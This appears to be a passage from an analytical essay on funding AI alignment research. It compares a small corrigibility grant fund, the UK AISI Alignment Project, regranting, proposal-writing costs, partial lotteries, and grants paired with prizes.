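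Contact with Harms seems to have helped. Kahn and Saudek had discussed corrigibility with Harms for months before the deadline, but they began as strangers who got in touch after hearing Harms on a podcast. Nick R. first wrote to Harms in August. *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* mentions several grantees who returned with much better proposals after Harms more or less rejected their early ones. Someone working for a bounty might have spent months on the same weak idea before anyone objected.

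According to a comment under *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, the fund was expected at launch to run short of applications or reviewing time. But Harms ran out of money first, and listed nine more applicants as promising enough for other funders to consider. At the median request of $25,000, supporting all nine would have cost another $225,000. At least for this fund, extra money would have done more than extra expert time.

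Small grants used to be easier to get. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, and made 327 grants averaging about $37,000. Later, when its income was uncertain, the fund put on hold roughly the lowest-ranked 40% of the grants it would otherwise have made. A commenter on the forum version of the report, *Long-Term Future Fund*, had met an applicant who didn't know about the hold. Grants protect people who have received them, but an applicant who gives notice at work because a grant seems likely can end up with neither the job nor the grant.

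### Large funds want an employer

The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads, is much larger. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7.5% of applications. The £27 million available works out to about £450,000 per project, more than four times the total Harms gave out in the first round.

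OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, would pay for more of the projects reviewers had already vetted, without changing how they were chosen. "Independent" here means independent of the leading AI companies, so the researchers may still belong to an institution. The three projects UK AISI chose as examples come from professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford and from LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded.

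The government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, welcomed "everyone", including people just beginning to explore the subject, but only academic institutions, non-profits and companies were eligible. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says the lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant, so a doctoral student whom the university didn't employ could only be a collaborator.

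Independent researchers could apply, and UK AISI would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the money. Career changers without evidence of having delivered work in the field were less likely to succeed. The grant wouldn't pay for training, because teams were expected to have the necessary skills already. UK AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, after progress reports, so somebody had to cover the first month's costs. Unlike a university, a person with no savings can't do that.

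Shortlisted applicants had about three weeks of help from a UK AISI researcher to improve their proposals, and the others got no individual feedback. UK AISI had said the next round would open in summer 2026, but later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year.

The AI company Thinking Machines offers smaller grants that don't require a host. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites anyone with a suitable safety project on openly available models to apply for up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service. Credits can remove the computing costs that make bounties so risky, but they don't cover living expenses.

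### Regranting

In regranting, a donor chooses several people and gives each a budget to spend without asking a committee. For example, the donor might give five alignment researchers $100,000 each. One of them might then read a good forum post by a stranger, talk to the author, and offer $10,000 for the next experiment, even if the author didn't know that money was available.

Harms's fund works much the same way. Peter McCluskey, a long-standing donor to alignment research, wanted more work on corrigibility and provided the money. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that houses the fund, chose Harms to manage it. Lightcone formally approves each payment, and Harms can't make awards to relatives or to anyone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

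Regranting suits applicants whom experts disagree about. Suppose each of five regranters independently has a 10% chance of wanting to fund an unusual applicant. The chance that at least one does is 41%. If the same five sat on a committee that decided by majority, the chance of funding would be less than 1%. But a harmful or foolish project also needs only one supporter. Regranters may also know the same people and share the same tastes, which would make both the advantages and the risks smaller than these figures suggest.

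### The cost of writing proposals

Grants also use up applicants' time. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) models researchers who have ideas of differing value and decide how much effort to put into their proposals. Better ideas are easier to write up, and the funder supports the strongest proposals. In the model, writing a proposal sharpens the idea, which makes up for a third of the effort. The rest is time the researchers could have spent on research.

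When a funder supports only a few proposals, the strongest applicants have to outdo people whose ideas are almost as good. Those people will keep improving their proposals until the research time they lose is worth as much as the grant, so the winners have to work nearly as hard. The table applies the paper's example to a case where the best idea is worth $100,000 and judges never make mistakes.

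| Share of ideas funded | Average value of a funded project | Research lost to proposals, per funded project | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | $66,000 | $38,000 | $28,000 |
| 15% | $81,000 | $63,000 | $18,000 |
| 8% | $86,000 | $73,000 | $13,000 |

As funding gets scarcer, the chosen projects improve but the net gain from each one falls. Judges make mistakes, which reduces the effort wasted on applications because extra polish is less likely to change who wins. If winning also brings prestige or promotion, researchers put more effort into applying than the science justifies, and a competition with few awards can do more harm than good.

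Myers gives some reason to doubt that proposals waste so much. The 2,640 US professors surveyed expected to spend about seven hours a week raising money, but those who planned to spend more time on it didn't plan significantly less research. Writing a proposal may partly be early work on the project, though that is little use to an outside researcher who has to drop the project after a rejection.

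The small corrigibility grants seem to waste little of applicants' time. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* tells applicants that something has probably gone wrong if writing an application takes more than a few hours. At three hours each, 100 applications would take 300 hours, worth about $12,000 at the MATS rate, or 9% of the money awarded. But applicants may spend longer than they are told to. Gross and Bergstrom describe an Australian medical funder that halved the length of its application form in 2014, after which researchers spent more time on their proposals.

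Fellowship applications may take more of applicants' time. Suppose the 804 people who reached the last stage of the summer 2026 MATS round spent 35 hours each and the other 1,399 spent five. The total would be about 35,000 hours, or 279 for each of the 126 offers. That is about seven weeks of full-time work for each place on a twelve-week fellowship. About 26% of applicants had also applied in an earlier year, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*.

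Bounties don't require proposals, but a researcher may work unpaid for nine months and then lose the bounty to someone who finishes first. Few grant applications could waste that much of one person's time.

### Lotteries and past success

One of the two remedies Gross and Bergstrom suggest is a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council and the Volkswagen Foundation have both used one. Good applicants put less work into their proposals because they are competing only for a chance of funding.

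Suppose that, in the example, 45% of proposals qualify for the draw and the funder can afford 8%. The average funded project is worth $66,000, down from $86,000 in an ordinary competition, but the research lost per funded project falls from $73,000 to $38,000. The net gain per funded project is $28,000, more than twice that of the ordinary competition.

A lottery would also give newcomers who qualified the same chance as famous applicants. If Harms had drawn eight winners from the 25 or so applications that looked promising at first, each would have had about a one-in-three chance. But a lottery depends on reviewers removing the weak proposals quickly. If a language model can make most proposals look acceptable, many of the winners won't be able to do the work. People also have more reason to send in mediocre applications. A short interview before the draw would help, but it would take some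 expert time.

The other remedy is to fund people for past success. This rewards research instead of proposals, but Gross and Bergstrom warn that it could help those already ahead and create new barriers for under-represented groups. Suppose two equally able researchers could each produce one good paper for every $20,000. One already has three papers and the other has none. A funder who pays $20,000 for each paper from the previous year gives the first researcher $60,000. That pays for three more papers, which bring in another $60,000 the next year. After five years the first researcher has 18 papers and the second still has none.

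A bounty or retroactive prize also rewards past work, but it requires only one good result instead of a long record, so a newcomer who can afford to produce that result can compete. For a newcomer who can't, a small grant up front may do more good than a much larger prize later.

### A grant first, then a prize

The Corrigibility Research Fund was set up to provide both grants and prizes. Harms hoped a grant would get a project started and prizes would then support it more fully if it turned out well. The average first-round grant of $16,500 would cover about two and a half months at the MATS rate, and the average team prize of $6,250 would cover roughly another month. At these sizes, researchers would depend on the grant to do the work and receive the prize as a bonus.

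Nobody has yet had time to win a prize for work funded by a first-round grant, and Harms doesn't necessarily expect results before 2027. Hudson did the reverse, winning $14,000 for an existing paper and then a $20,000 grant for a new research group. The finished paper gave Harms better evidence than a proposal would have. Harms hoped the grant would encourage larger funders to support the group.

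Harms turned down more than 90 applications, but rejected applicants can still win a prize if they do the work anyway. This corrects some of the mistakes a grantmaker makes in choosing between proposals, though only for people who can support themselves in the meantime. Harms judges both the applications and the prizes, so a researcher whose approach Harms dislikes may be rejected twice for the same reason. A sponsor could avoid this by having somebody else award the prizes.
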